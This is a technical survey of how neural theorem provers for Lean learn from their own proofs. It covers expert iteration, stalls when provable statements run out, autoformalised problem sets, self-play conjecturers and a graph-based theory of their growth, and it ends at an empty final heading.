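On miniF2F, adding tactic scores to training on the verdict raised the result by a little over one point, or about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet, they added about one point at 32 attempts and nothing at 64. With DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as the starting model, tactic scores alone did as well on miniF2F as both signals. Giving sound and faulty tactics the same penalty lowered STP-Lean's miniF2F score by only half a point at 64 attempts, which fits the arithmetic above.

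The gain may be small because a tactic can run without error and still not be useful. In the small theorem, Lean accepts `right`, but the proof can't be finished after it. Lean checks that a step follows the rules, but not whether the proof can be finished from there, which determines the step's value.

### Combining plans with search

Aristotle uses both approaches. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language, rewrites it as a series of lemmas (smaller results that lead to the theorem), and translates the lemma statements into Lean. A tree search then tries to prove each lemma and then the theorem. If the search fails, the system marks which lemmas have proofs and prompts the model to keep those and revise the rest. Gaps in the written proof cannot get into the final result, because a problem counts as solved only when Aristotle has a complete machine-checked proof.

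A step in the search may contain several tactics with comments in plain English, and the model can reason at length before choosing a step. Harmonic's team required the comments early in training. The model later kept writing them with only the rewards to encourage it, which suggests that they helped the search. The model trains on the proofs it finds, in the style of expert iteration. Each goal inside a proof is also a theorem with its own proof, so one completed proof yields many training examples.

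At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. It handled geometry outside Lean, with its own program. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached the gold-medal score with formal proofs that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score with solutions in ordinary language, which a human has to judge.

### Current results

miniF2F was once a hard test and now separates only the weaker systems. Kripner and Straka collect these results on its 244 test problems:

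| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Tree search over separate goals | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | Search over whole proof states | 73.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | Search over whole proof states | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 88.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with a planning model | Search with a written plan | 95.1% |
| Seed-Prover | Written reasoning with frequent Lean feedback | 99.6% |

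Seed-Prover solved all but one of the benchmark's problems. The ranking does not show that whole-proof generation beats tree search, because the systems also differ in size, number of attempts and Lean version. NanoProof has one billion parameters and learned almost from scratch. One complete run of its training and final evaluation took roughly a thousandth of the computation used just to pretrain BFS-Prover's base model. It still scored higher than HyperTree Proof Search, using about a ninetieth as much computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search could match large language models given equal computation.

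PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, is harder. Kripner and Straka say NanoProof is not strong enough for it. AlphaProof's paper includes a proof of one PutnamBench problem, B5 from 2018. When a reader in Wieser's thread tried to run that proof in a newer version of Lean, it failed at a tactic whose behaviour had changed. A proof script is tied to the versions of Lean and its library that it was written in.

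Researchers have also begun to test provers on open questions, especially those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes Aristotle's Lean proof of that problem in January 2026 as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the known literature. People still ran Aristotle on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro to get the proof, then ran it again to simplify the result. A mathematician also had to work with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a proof that people could follow.

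*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares a new prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, on six Erdős problems. h1 proved five, but every attempt at the sixth, number 125, exceeded Lean's time limit. The main cost comparison covers only the five problems that all the compared systems solved, and its average cost per success leaves out groups of attempts that found no proof. The comparison can therefore show which system proves these five more cheaply, but not which could prove more of the open problems.

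## Stalls when the supply of provable statements runs out

A prover that trains on its own proofs learns only from the statements it manages to prove. At first, it proves many easy statements, and training on those proofs brings slightly harder statements within reach. If everything left in the problem set is far too hard, the searches find nothing new, and the next network trains on almost the same data as the last. During such a curriculum stall, Lean still checks each attempt exactly but rejects nearly all of them.

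### Ten thousand attempts for one proof

If each attempt at a statement succeeds with the same probability, the average number of attempts per proof is one divided by that probability. The table assumes six minutes per search on an A100, the average that Polu and colleagues reported. Its last column gives the expected result of 16 attempts at each of 1,000 equally hard statements.

| Chance of a proof per attempt | Attempts per proof | Search time per proof | Proved out of 1,000 |
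|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 hour | 815 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 hours | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 days | 16 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6 weeks | 2 |

The chance can fall this fast because proofs have several steps. If an attempt has a 10% chance of getting each step right, a one-step proof succeeds 10% of the time and a four-step proof 0.01% of the time. In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of subgoals, and that splitting a theorem into lemmas reduces the exponent to the number of subgoals in the largest piece. Two lemmas of two steps each would take about 100 attempts apiece, compared with 10,000 for the whole theorem. They assume that the subgoals succeed independently and that the prover already has suitable lemmas, which are often hard to find.

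Failed attempts contribute little because a model gets almost no signal until it completes a proof or a subgoal. In *Bourbaki*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025) partly blame this lack of feedback for the slow progress on PutnamBench.

Whether training can improve a prover on the hardest statements depends on what else is in the problem set. Suppose the set has 1,000 statements at each of the four levels in the table, and several hundred proofs at one level raise the chance that an attempt succeeds at the next level to 10% but don't help with the levels beyond it. With 16 attempts per statement, the prover finds about 815 proofs at the first level in round one, as many at the second level in round two, and reaches the hardest level in round four. Without the two middle levels, the chance of success on the hardest statements stays at 0.01% per attempt, and the prover makes 16,000 attempts on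 them each round to find one or two proofs.

### The first statement curriculum

Polu and colleagues first ran expert iteration on Mathlib's statements alone. In each of eight rounds, the prover attempted about 25,000 training statements once each, expanding up to 512 proof states per attempt and trying eight tactics at each state. After each round, they retrained the starting network on the human proofs and all the machine proofs found so far. Removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the process stable.

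On held-out Mathlib statements, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 56.3% before the first round to 62.6% after the last. The improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling added about 2 points. If the trend continued, the next 2 points would take about nine more rounds.

The machine proofs improved the network even though Mathlib already contains a human proof of every training statement. The share of training statements the prover proved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof became shorter. This net gain of about 2,100 statements took about 200,000 searches, or about 100 per additional statement. Most of the searches were on statements it could already prove, though such searches can still find shorter or different proofs.

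Extra searches with an unchanged network also raise the score. The initial network proved 56.3% of the held-out statements with one attempt, 66.3% with eight and 72.0% with 64. All eight rounds of training raised the one-attempt score by less than giving the initial network eight attempts did. However, the gain from training applies to every later theorem without extra search, and it remains at larger search budgets, where the final network proved 75.8% with 64 attempts.

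Polu and colleagues compared expert iteration with a second loop that kept searching with the initial network and never retrained it. For each loop, they counted every held-out statement that any of its networks had proved so far. To compare the loops at equal computation, they adjusted the second loop's curve to estimate its result if all the computation that expert iteration spent on training statements and retraining had gone into searching the held-out statements instead. Expert iteration still improved considerably faster. But the adjusted curve is an extrapolation, and some of the advantage may come from pooling the results of several networks, which are likely to prove more between them than one network searching repeatedly.

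A second experiment tested whether expert iteration could progress from easy statements to hard ones without seeing any proofs of the hard ones. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and controlled both the number of layers combined, from zero to six, and the complexity of the expressions. The researchers supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy inequalities. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 statements at the deepest level, while repeated search with the initial network proved none within the same budget.

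In the third experiment, the researchers targeted miniF2F, whose contest problems differ a lot from Mathlib's general theorems. They formalised 327 exercises by hand, 302 from two textbooks for school contests and 25 from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. In each round, they made eight attempts at each exercise and one at each of the remaining statements.

| Training statements | Held-out Mathlib, 1 attempt | miniF2F validation, 1 attempt | miniF2F test, 64 attempts |
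|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 56.3% | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| Mathlib only | 62.6% | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 61.7% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

The extra statements improved the miniF2F score and slightly lowered the Mathlib score. They also raised the number of attempts per round from about 25,000 to 33,000, so Polu and colleagues ran a control on Mathlib alone with two attempts per statement, or about 50,000 per round. By the end, the prover had solved only 100 of the 327 exercises, and about 64 attempts at each of the others had produced no proof. Polu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of density, meaning too few exercises of intermediate difficulty. The whole run took about 2,000 A100-days.

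### Translating problems by the million

People can write 327 statements by hand, but not millions. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements, removes this limit. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from about a million problems, an average of about 80 formal versions per problem. The main training loop used an average of about one and a half TPU-minutes per statement, and translation used slightly more.

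*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of each round, and they show a stall. The researchers started with 928,000 problems in ordinary language, mostly from a public collection called Numina. Two translation models, trained on different examples, wrote formal versions of each problem. The researchers discarded versions that Lean couldn't read or that another language model judged unfaithful to the original. They added statements in stages, and in each round the latest prover attempted each statement 16 times.

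| Round | Translated statements | Proved so far | Newly proved | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 72,400 | 52% |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 56,300 | 48% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 32,500 | 60% |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 264,600 | 48% |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 10,700 | 49% |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 6,700 | 50% |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 444,500 | 54% |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 28,000 | 56% |
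| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 12,500 | 57% |

The number of new proofs fell sharply whenever the set of statements stayed the same, and recovered only when the researchers added statements. In round 7, nearly all the added statements were second versions of problems already in the set, produced by the other translation model, so much of that round's jump came from new wordings of old problems. The variety did help a little. A prover trained on both versions scored 57.6% on miniF2F, compared with about 56% for provers trained on either one alone.

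A pass over the full collection, including 140,000 statements from the older Lean Workbook set, took 384 H100 GPU-hours to generate proofs and 80,000 CPU-hours to check them. If rounds 7 and 9 both used this much computation, round 7 needed about 64 attempts and 11 CPU-minutes of checking per newly proved statement, while round 9 needed about 2,200 attempts and 6 CPU-hours. With the same checker and computing budget, each new proof took more than 30 times as much computation in round 9.

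In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on about 82,000 translated statements from an extension of Lean Workbook. They proved 13.1% and disproved 3.9%, using 21,364 processor-days in total, or about 36 processor-hours for each statement settled. Statements that stayed open took up 98.5% of that time, at more than seven hours each. The number of proofs found fell roughly exponentially with proof length, so the remaining proofs are probably longer and need more computation to find.

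Still, one prover may solve a statement that another fails to solve. Lin and colleagues proved 30,300 of the 140,000 Lean Workbook statements, while published proofs from earlier provers covered 15,700. Lin and colleagues' total grew by roughly 1,000 per round, even though the set gained no new statements. According to *Ax-Prover* (2025), Kimina-Prover solved 25% of the roughly 104,000 formal competition problems in *NuminaMath-LEAN* during training, and people proved another 11%. At least a seventh of the problems that Kimina-Prover left unsolved were therefore provable.

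Other statements cannot be proved because the translation made them false. Lin and colleagues give the example of a problem stating that if log *x* is negative, then *x* lies between 0 and 1. All 16 attempts to prove one formal version failed, which they attribute to its wording. But that version is false in Lean, where the logarithm of a negative number equals the logarithm of its absolute value, so *x* = −1/2 is a counterexample.

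### Density and closeness to the target

The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that even large problem sets can have few statements of useful difficulty. Among 508,000 statements that their final prover could prove, only 30,000, or about 6%, had between one and four successes in 16 attempts. Most of the others were too easy for it to learn much from, and more than 40% of the whole translated set had no proof. How much a prover can improve therefore depends mainly on how many statements are slightly harder than those it can prove reliably, and little on the size of the set.

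Those statements must also require the same skills as the target. When Lin and colleagues added Mathlib proofs to the training data in round 6, the ProofNet score rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, but the miniF2F score fell from 56.6% to 54.1%. Mathlib and ProofNet involve a lot of work with abstract definitions, whereas miniF2F problems need long arguments from a few elementary facts. Across rounds and training settings, provers that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

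AlphaProof's results differ by subject, possibly for a similar reason. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Hubert and colleagues report that increasing the computing budget from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised its score on past olympiad problems in number theory from 38.6% to 61.3%, but in combinatorics only from 11.2% to 13.5%. AlphaProof's translation model was better at algebra and number theory than at olympiad problems overall, so its training set may have contained fewer sound combinatorics statements. Combinatorics could also be harder for it to prove.

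For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants of the target problem, the closest possible training set, and trained on them. Using 500 TPU-days per problem, it reached 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. Those runs used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour searches, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the variants.

### Allotting the attempts

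With a fixed problem set, developers can still choose how much search each statement gets. Wu and colleagues first searched each statement for at most 50 seconds, then raised the limit in later rounds to as much as an hour. They stopped searching for proofs of a statement and its negation once either was proved, except for some statements whose proofs were needlessly long. Later they ranked the open statements with a critic, a network trained to judge how close a proof state is to completion, and searched only the top half. This saves time, but a critic trained on earlier successes may rank unfamiliar provable statements too low.

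AlphaProof makes the choice continuously. Kripner and Straka explain that its scheduling program, the matchmaker, favours statements at the edge of the prover's ability. Like NanoProof's version, it turns away from statements after repeated success or failure, and the supplement gives its weights:

| Status of the statement | Sampling weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting (at the edge of the prover's ability) | 1 |
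| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

For example, suppose a set has 1,000 interesting statements, 5,000 undecided ones and 4,000 fully proved ones. Uniform sampling would give the interesting statements 10% of the attempts. The weights give them 66%, the undecided ones 33% and the proved ones 0.3%. If only 50 interesting statements were left and the other counts stayed the same, the undecided ones would get about 90% of the attempts, and the matchmaker could no longer avoid the compute-heavy rows of the first table.

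A statement's first search uses 250 simulations, and each failure multiplies that number by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement reaches the limit after 27 failures, having used about 100,000 simulations in total. Half of all attempts try to disprove the statement, so the program can permanently drop those it disproves. NanoProof also lowers the priority of any theorem with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

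Lin and colleagues tested which statements to use when they continued training their final prover with GRPO. They grouped the statements by the share of attempts in which the prover had already succeeded:

| Share of successful attempts | Statements | miniF2F score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/4 | 30,000 | 58.2% |
| Up to 1/2 | 62,000 | 60.4% |
| Up to 3/4 | 115,000 | 59.8% |
| Any success | 200,000 | 59.2% |

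Leaving out the easiest statements helped slightly, but training on only the hardest gave the worst results, perhaps because there were fewer of them. The differences are small, and the groups vary in size as well as difficulty. All four groups exclude statements with no successes because GRPO can't learn from them.

This extra training mostly made the prover succeed more often on problems it could already solve. With 32 attempts per problem, it raised the miniF2F score from 57.5% to 60.5%. With 3,200 attempts, the two provers scored almost the same, at 62.7% and 63.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the training made the prover's attempts less varied, so extra attempts found fewer new proofs.

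## Provers that write their own conjectures

A prover that has solved what it can of its problem set needs new statements slightly harder than those it can already prove. The system can write these itself using a conjecturer, a model that generates statements for the prover to attempt. The conjecturer is often the same network as the prover. The proof assistant checks every proof exactly, so a false conjecture cannot enter the training data as a theorem, but no program checks whether a true conjecture was worth proving.

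### One network in two roles

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes the Self-play Theorem Prover, which starts from a language model and first trains it on a library of human proofs, both to write conjectures and to prove theorems. Each training example for conjecturing uses a lemma and two theorems from the same library file whose proofs both use the lemma. Given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, the model learns to write the second theorem.

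Each round of self-play then has four steps:

1. The program takes statements from the problem set that the prover has already proved, along with a lemma that each proof used. From these the network writes new conjectures.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the problem set. The program keeps at most as many conjectures as there are unproved statements, so the problem set gets at least half of the attempts.
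3. The proof assistant checks the attempts. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it proved in fewer than half of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that were barely provable.

"Barely provable" means that between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded. A conjecture with no successes may be false, and one with nine or more is too easy. At least one successful proof must also use the lemma the conjecturer received, which keeps the conjecture related to its source.

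A second filter removes conjectures that are hard only because they are complicated. It uses a ratio that Dong and Ma call elegancy:

```
elegancy = length of shortest proof found / length of conjecture
```

The program scores each conjecture by dividing the length of its shortest proof by the length of its statement. A 60-symbol conjecture whose shortest proof has 180 symbols scores 3, while a 400-symbol conjecture whose shortest proof has 100 symbols scores 0.25. The program discards the lowest-scoring 20% in each round.

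Dong and Ma give a few conjectures from the last round. The network started from the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 and produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques. It also started from the statement that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so this conjecture is weaker than the theorem it came from. Dong and Ma suggest that it may still help the network connect algebra with number theory.

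### What the conjectures added

The main run, in Lean, lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures, 241 million attempted proofs and 51.3 billion tokens. The system proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in a version of Lean Workbook without duplicate translations. Dong and Ma compare this with the 13.1% that InternLM2.5-StepProver reached through expert iteration alone, but that prover had a different base model, search method and computing budget, so the doubling doesn't measure the effect of the conjecturer. Lin and colleagues' prover, which also had no conjecturer, proved about 22% of the full Lean Workbook, but it was trained on a much larger problem set, and the full collection counts several translations of some problems.

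Dong and Ma's own control runs are better evidence. They ran ordinary expert iteration from the same starting network, with 64 attempts at each unproved statement to match self-play's total attempts per round. Self-play proved more of Lean Workbook for the same number of attempts, and it also beat a stronger version of expert iteration that kept producing new proofs of statements it had already solved.

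A longer run in Isabelle, another proof assistant, shows why. After the system had proved 11.4% of the translated Lean Workbook, it made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements, and only 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. Expert iteration on the problem set alone would have had almost no new proofs to learn from at that point.

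Some of the remaining statements have no proof. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved Lean statements at random, judged 13 of them unprovable, and estimated that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. That estimate is probably slightly too high, because one of the seven statements they judged provable is false. It claims that if a + b divides a² + b² for two different natural numbers a and b, then ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and the claim fails for a = 0 and b = 1.

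The next table shows the share of benchmark problems that each prover solved at least once in 128 or 3,200 attempts. All four provers share one base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT.

| Further training | miniF2F, 128 | miniF2F, 3,200 | ProofNet, 128 | ProofNet, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
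| Self-play, Lean Workbook only, 24 rounds | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| Self-play, full run | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped far more on miniF2F's contest problems than on ProofNet's undergraduate ones, perhaps because Lean Workbook is also mostly contest-style problems. On PutnamBench, the full system solved 8 of 644 problems, and the best earlier prover solved 6. Later provers have scored much higher on miniF2F, so the comparison within the table matters more than the absolute numbers.

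The full run also steered the conjecturer towards the benchmarks' validation problems, which are separate from the test problems. After round 24, each unproved validation problem had 128 times as much influence on the choice of conjectures as a Lean Workbook statement. This steering and the extra rounds may each explain part of the difference between the last two rows.

In a narrower test, Dong and Ma left proofs of conjectures out of the final training stage and kept only proofs of problem-set statements. With 128 attempts, the miniF2F score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% and the ProofNet score from 19.5% to 17.4%. The conjectures contributed more than these drops show, because a prover that had trained on conjectures found many of the remaining proofs.

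### Starting from the axioms

The Self-play Theorem Prover starts with a language model already trained on a great deal of human mathematics. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the loop could start from axioms alone. Their system, Minimo, is a randomly initialised network that writes conjectures and guides a Monte Carlo tree search for proofs. They ran it separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

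An untrained network would write mostly gibberish, so the program allows only continuations that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Fewer than 10% of samples fail, because they exceed the 150-token limit. Well-formed statements can still be false, and the prover initially proves only 10–20% of a batch.

Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 cannot succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. The program then stores the proof of the derived fact as if that fact had been the goal, a technique known as hindsight relabelling. Each search can yield hundreds of true statements this way, and both the prover and the conjecturer train on them. Without relabelling, the conjecturer received little feedback except that searches had timed out, and in all three subjects it ended up proposing only easy statements.

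After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, the longest proof had grown from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. The prover also improved on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a game that teaches Lean, without training on either. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. The experiment is small, but it shows that a prover can get better at problems people chose by training on problems it wrote itself.

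### Variations on a library and on one hard problem

Other systems vary statements that people have chosen. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave 40 files from Mathlib to OpenAI's o3 model and asked for as many similar theorems as possible. The model writes only the statements. A program adds the same two standard imports to each one and copies the variable declarations from the source file, because models that write everything themselves often import libraries that don't exist. New statements go into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

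| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 |
| Accepted by Lean as well-formed | 10,950 |
| Not already covered by Mathlib or an earlier conjecture | 4,130 |
| Not provable by Lean's automatic tactic `aesop` | 3,776 |

The last row includes false statements, which `aesop` can't prove either, so it is not a count of interesting theorems. "Not already covered" means that Lean's search command found no existing result that settles the statement directly, so a slight rewording of a known theorem can pass. Onda and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on conjectures generated from one file about interiors and closures in topology. They report that such targeted training can improve proving in that area, and that their system verified several nontrivial theorems about related kinds of sets.

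AlphaProof can train on millions of variants of a single hard problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. If the problem is a theorem about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. Proving easier variants can teach the network techniques that help it prove the original.

The scores in Hubert and colleagues' supplement imply that this process, with its much larger computing budget, solved about 37% of the number theory problems but only 8% of the combinatorics problems from past olympiads that 12-hour searches had left unsolved.

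A conjecturer is easier to judge when it writes variants of a fixed target, because if the variants become pointless, the prover visibly fails to solve the target. Systems that write conjectures for general training don't have this test.

### Why conjectures grow long instead of deep

"Barely provable" describes a success rate, which a conjecturer can easily lower. Suppose the prover succeeds on each of seven easy statements 80% of the time. If the conjecturer joins them with "and", and the successes are independent, the prover proves the combined statement only 21% of the time. This is below the limit of 25%, so the statement counts as challenging although it contains no new idea.

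Dong and Ma illustrate the format with a conjecture that, for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 1, two sums are each at least 3/4. The first sum simplifies to 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*, which is always at least 9, and the second is exactly 3.

Minimo shows the same tendency. Its early conjectures in group theory included *e* = *e*, where *e* is the element that changes nothing when combined with another. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))). If we replace (*g*⁻¹)² with *e*, both sides simplify to *e*. The proof takes nine steps because the statement has many parts to simplify.

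Poesia and colleagues blame Minimo's fixed library. The system starts every proof from the axioms and cannot cite theorems it proved in earlier rounds. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so the search soon fails to reach deep results but can still prove longer versions of shallow ones. They propose letting the library grow, but a larger library gives the search more possible steps at every point, so the system would also have to learn which theorems are relevant.

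The elegancy filter penalises padding directly, but it always removes the lowest-scoring 20% of a batch. If most conjectures in a batch are padded, most of the padded ones still pass.

The conjectures also tend to narrow in topic. Lean Workbook contains many inequalities, and in early experiments Dong and Ma found that after several rounds the conjectures were mostly about algebraic manipulation, even when the source statements included number theory. A small advantage in passing the filters is enough to cause this. If 60% of conjectures are inequalities, and an inequality is one and a half times as likely to pass as any other conjecture, then a conjecturer that reproduces its training data will write about 92% inequalities after five rounds.

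Dong and Ma limit how often each lemma can appear in the conjecturer's inputs, and they re-weight the selected conjectures by topic. Each unproved statement in the problem set adds weight to the conjecture most similar to it. Suppose three conjectures are inequalities and one is about number theory, while the unproved statements are split evenly between the two subjects. The number theory conjecture then gets half of the weight instead of a quarter. They also cap the weight any one conjecture can receive.

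The similarity score comes from the network being trained, so it lacks the proof assistant's reliability. The re-weighting also ties the conjecturer to topics in a problem set that people compiled. Dong and Ma's main protection against conjectures becoming less varied therefore depends on that problem set, although they present self-play as a way to improve indefinitely without more data.

A third difficulty is that each role changes the other's training data. As the prover improves, it may go from proving a conjecture in 3 of 32 attempts to proving it in 20, after which neither role trains on it. The prover trains only on proofs from the last three rounds, so it can forget skills that recent conjectures don't use. Dong and Ma therefore retrain the base model from time to time on all the correct proofs so far. They do the same at the end of the run, using only proofs of statements that the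 prover proved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

### Scoring what is interesting

A more direct remedy would be to score how interesting a conjecture is. Poesia and colleagues describe an early example, the Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s. It arrived at prime numbers and the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes. It judged its conjectures by built-in principles and evidence it had collected, without trying to prove them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) pursues a learned measure.

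A learned measure of how interesting a theorem is needs a training signal that the proof assistant can't supply, because it accepts dull and profound theorems alike. The conjecturer can then exploit the measure's errors, a failure Schaul describes for any system that learns from a substitute for outside judgement. Usefulness is a more promising basis, since a program can count how many later proofs cite a theorem. But a system that also chooses which theorems to prove later could raise the count by proving trivial consequences of its own results.

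### Theorems as a graph

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study the conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer would keep improving. They use a graph whose nodes are theorems, and join two theorems with an edge only if every prover in a given class, such as all networks of a certain design, has nearly the same chance of proving either one.

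Their analysis rests on five assumptions. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows. After training on a collection of proved theorems, the new prover succeeds with at least a fixed probability *p* on all but a small share ε of that collection. Success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most *p*/2. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem. Finally, the graph is infinite and well connected.

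In each round, the conjecturer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. If *p* is 1/2, the prover succeeds on a typical neighbour at least a quarter of the time, so 16 attempts find a proof about 99% of the time. Training on the new proofs then raises the success rate on most of these theorems back to 1/2. Without that training, the success rate could fall to 1/4 after one step and to 0 after two.

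The connectivity condition requires a constant κ such that, for every finite set of theorems,

```
edges leaving the set ≥ (sum of neighbour counts in the set) / κ
```

If theorems lie along a line, each with two neighbours, a block of any length has only two edges leaving it, so no constant works. If the graph is a tree in which each theorem has three neighbours, a connected set of *k* theorems has *k* + 2 edges leaving it, and κ = 3 works. Within ten steps of one starting theorem there are 21 theorems on the line and 3,070 in the tree.

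When the condition holds, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove after *t* rounds is at least

```
C · [ (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) ]^(2t)
```

where *C* depends on the starting theorems and the graph. This grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). In the tree, training may fail on at most 5.6% of the theorems. At 2%, the guaranteed number grows by about 7.7% per round, or 35-fold over 48 rounds, the length of Dong and Ma's Lean run.

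### How plausible the assumptions are

The edges are harder to obtain than they look because the rule covers every prover in the class. If one network has memorised the proof of a theorem but cannot prove its neighbour, that is enough to remove the edge between them. Large networks can memorise, so a realistic class may leave few edges even between close variants. Similar wording does not reliably indicate an edge either. It is easy to find whole numbers whose squares satisfy *x*² + *y*² = *z*², but proving that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ is much harder.

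Chen and Li's example uses a group in which repeated multiplication by one element *g* produces every other element. Each theorem says that some power of *g* equals a given element, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying the given element by *g* leads to a neighbouring theorem whose exponent is one larger, so a prover that can exploit this relation should do about equally well on both. The neighbours are easy to list, but the theorems form a cycle, so from one starting theorem the conjecturer can reach at most two more per round. The example therefore illustrates what an edge is, but not exponential growth.

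Real conjecturers differ from the assumed list of neighbours. If Dong and Ma's conjecturer always produced statements that the prover could prove a quarter of the time, almost all of them would be proved within 32 attempts. In the Isabelle run, up to about half remained unproved after that many. The comparison is rough, because Dong and Ma deliberately favour difficult conjectures and some of the unproved statements were false, while the theorem graph leaves out false statements.

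The training assumption is the most demanding. The number of examples that Chen and Li require per round depends on the class of provers and the permitted error, not on how many theorems are already known. A class of fixed size must therefore always contain a network that can prove almost all of a growing collection of theorems. Statistical learning theory explains how a network can do well on new examples like those it trained on, but it does not guarantee that the class contains a good enough network.

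The guarantee also applies only to conjecturers that can move as easily from one theorem to another as back again, but Dong and Ma train theirs to move from proved statements towards harder ones.

### Counting theorems and measuring diversity

The number of theorems a prover can prove can grow exponentially while it learns almost no mathematics. A calculator that adds two numbers of up to *n* digits can compute 100 times as many sums when its limit rises by one digit. If the limit rose by one digit every round, the number of provable statements would grow exponentially, but all of them would be additions. Chen and Li recognise this problem and call the number of provable theorems an insufficient objective.

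They propose counting the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can prove. Suppose there are 100 theorems about inequalities and 100 about number theory, with each theorem one step from the others in its subject and hardly any links between subjects. A prover that can prove ten inequalities is within one step of 100 theorems, while one that can prove five theorems in each subject is within one step of all 200.

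For training, they turn this into a score for a collection of theorems. The score measures how evenly the positions reached by a few random steps from the collection cover the graph, from near 0 for a tiny part of it to 1 for full coverage. In the example, after one step, the ten inequalities score about 0.5 and the mixed collection scores about 1.

Their improved conjecturer chooses neighbours to raise this score. Suppose there are five subjects with 1,000 theorems each, and every theorem links to all the others in its subject and to one in each of the other four. A conjecturer that picks a neighbour at random leaves the subject about 0.4% of the time. The improved one leaves about 80% of the time, because the 999 neighbours in the same subject all lead to the same region and so count as roughly one option among five. Chen and Li prove that this speeds up exploration, but only for graphs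 with such a regular structure. For larger graphs, they propose training a network to estimate which theorems lead to the same region.

When the connectivity condition holds, every finite set of theorems is already diverse by this measure, so nothing needs correcting. The condition fails when the graph consists of clusters with few links between them, and a random conjecturer gets stuck in such a graph. The narrowing that Dong and Ma observed suggests that real theorem graphs may be clustered in this way, in which case the exponential guarantee would not apply to them.

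The diversity measure also does not account for mathematical value. It gives a cluster of padded inequalities the same credit as a cluster of equal size and similar connections around a theorem that mathematicians use every day.

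## What a proof checker does not check

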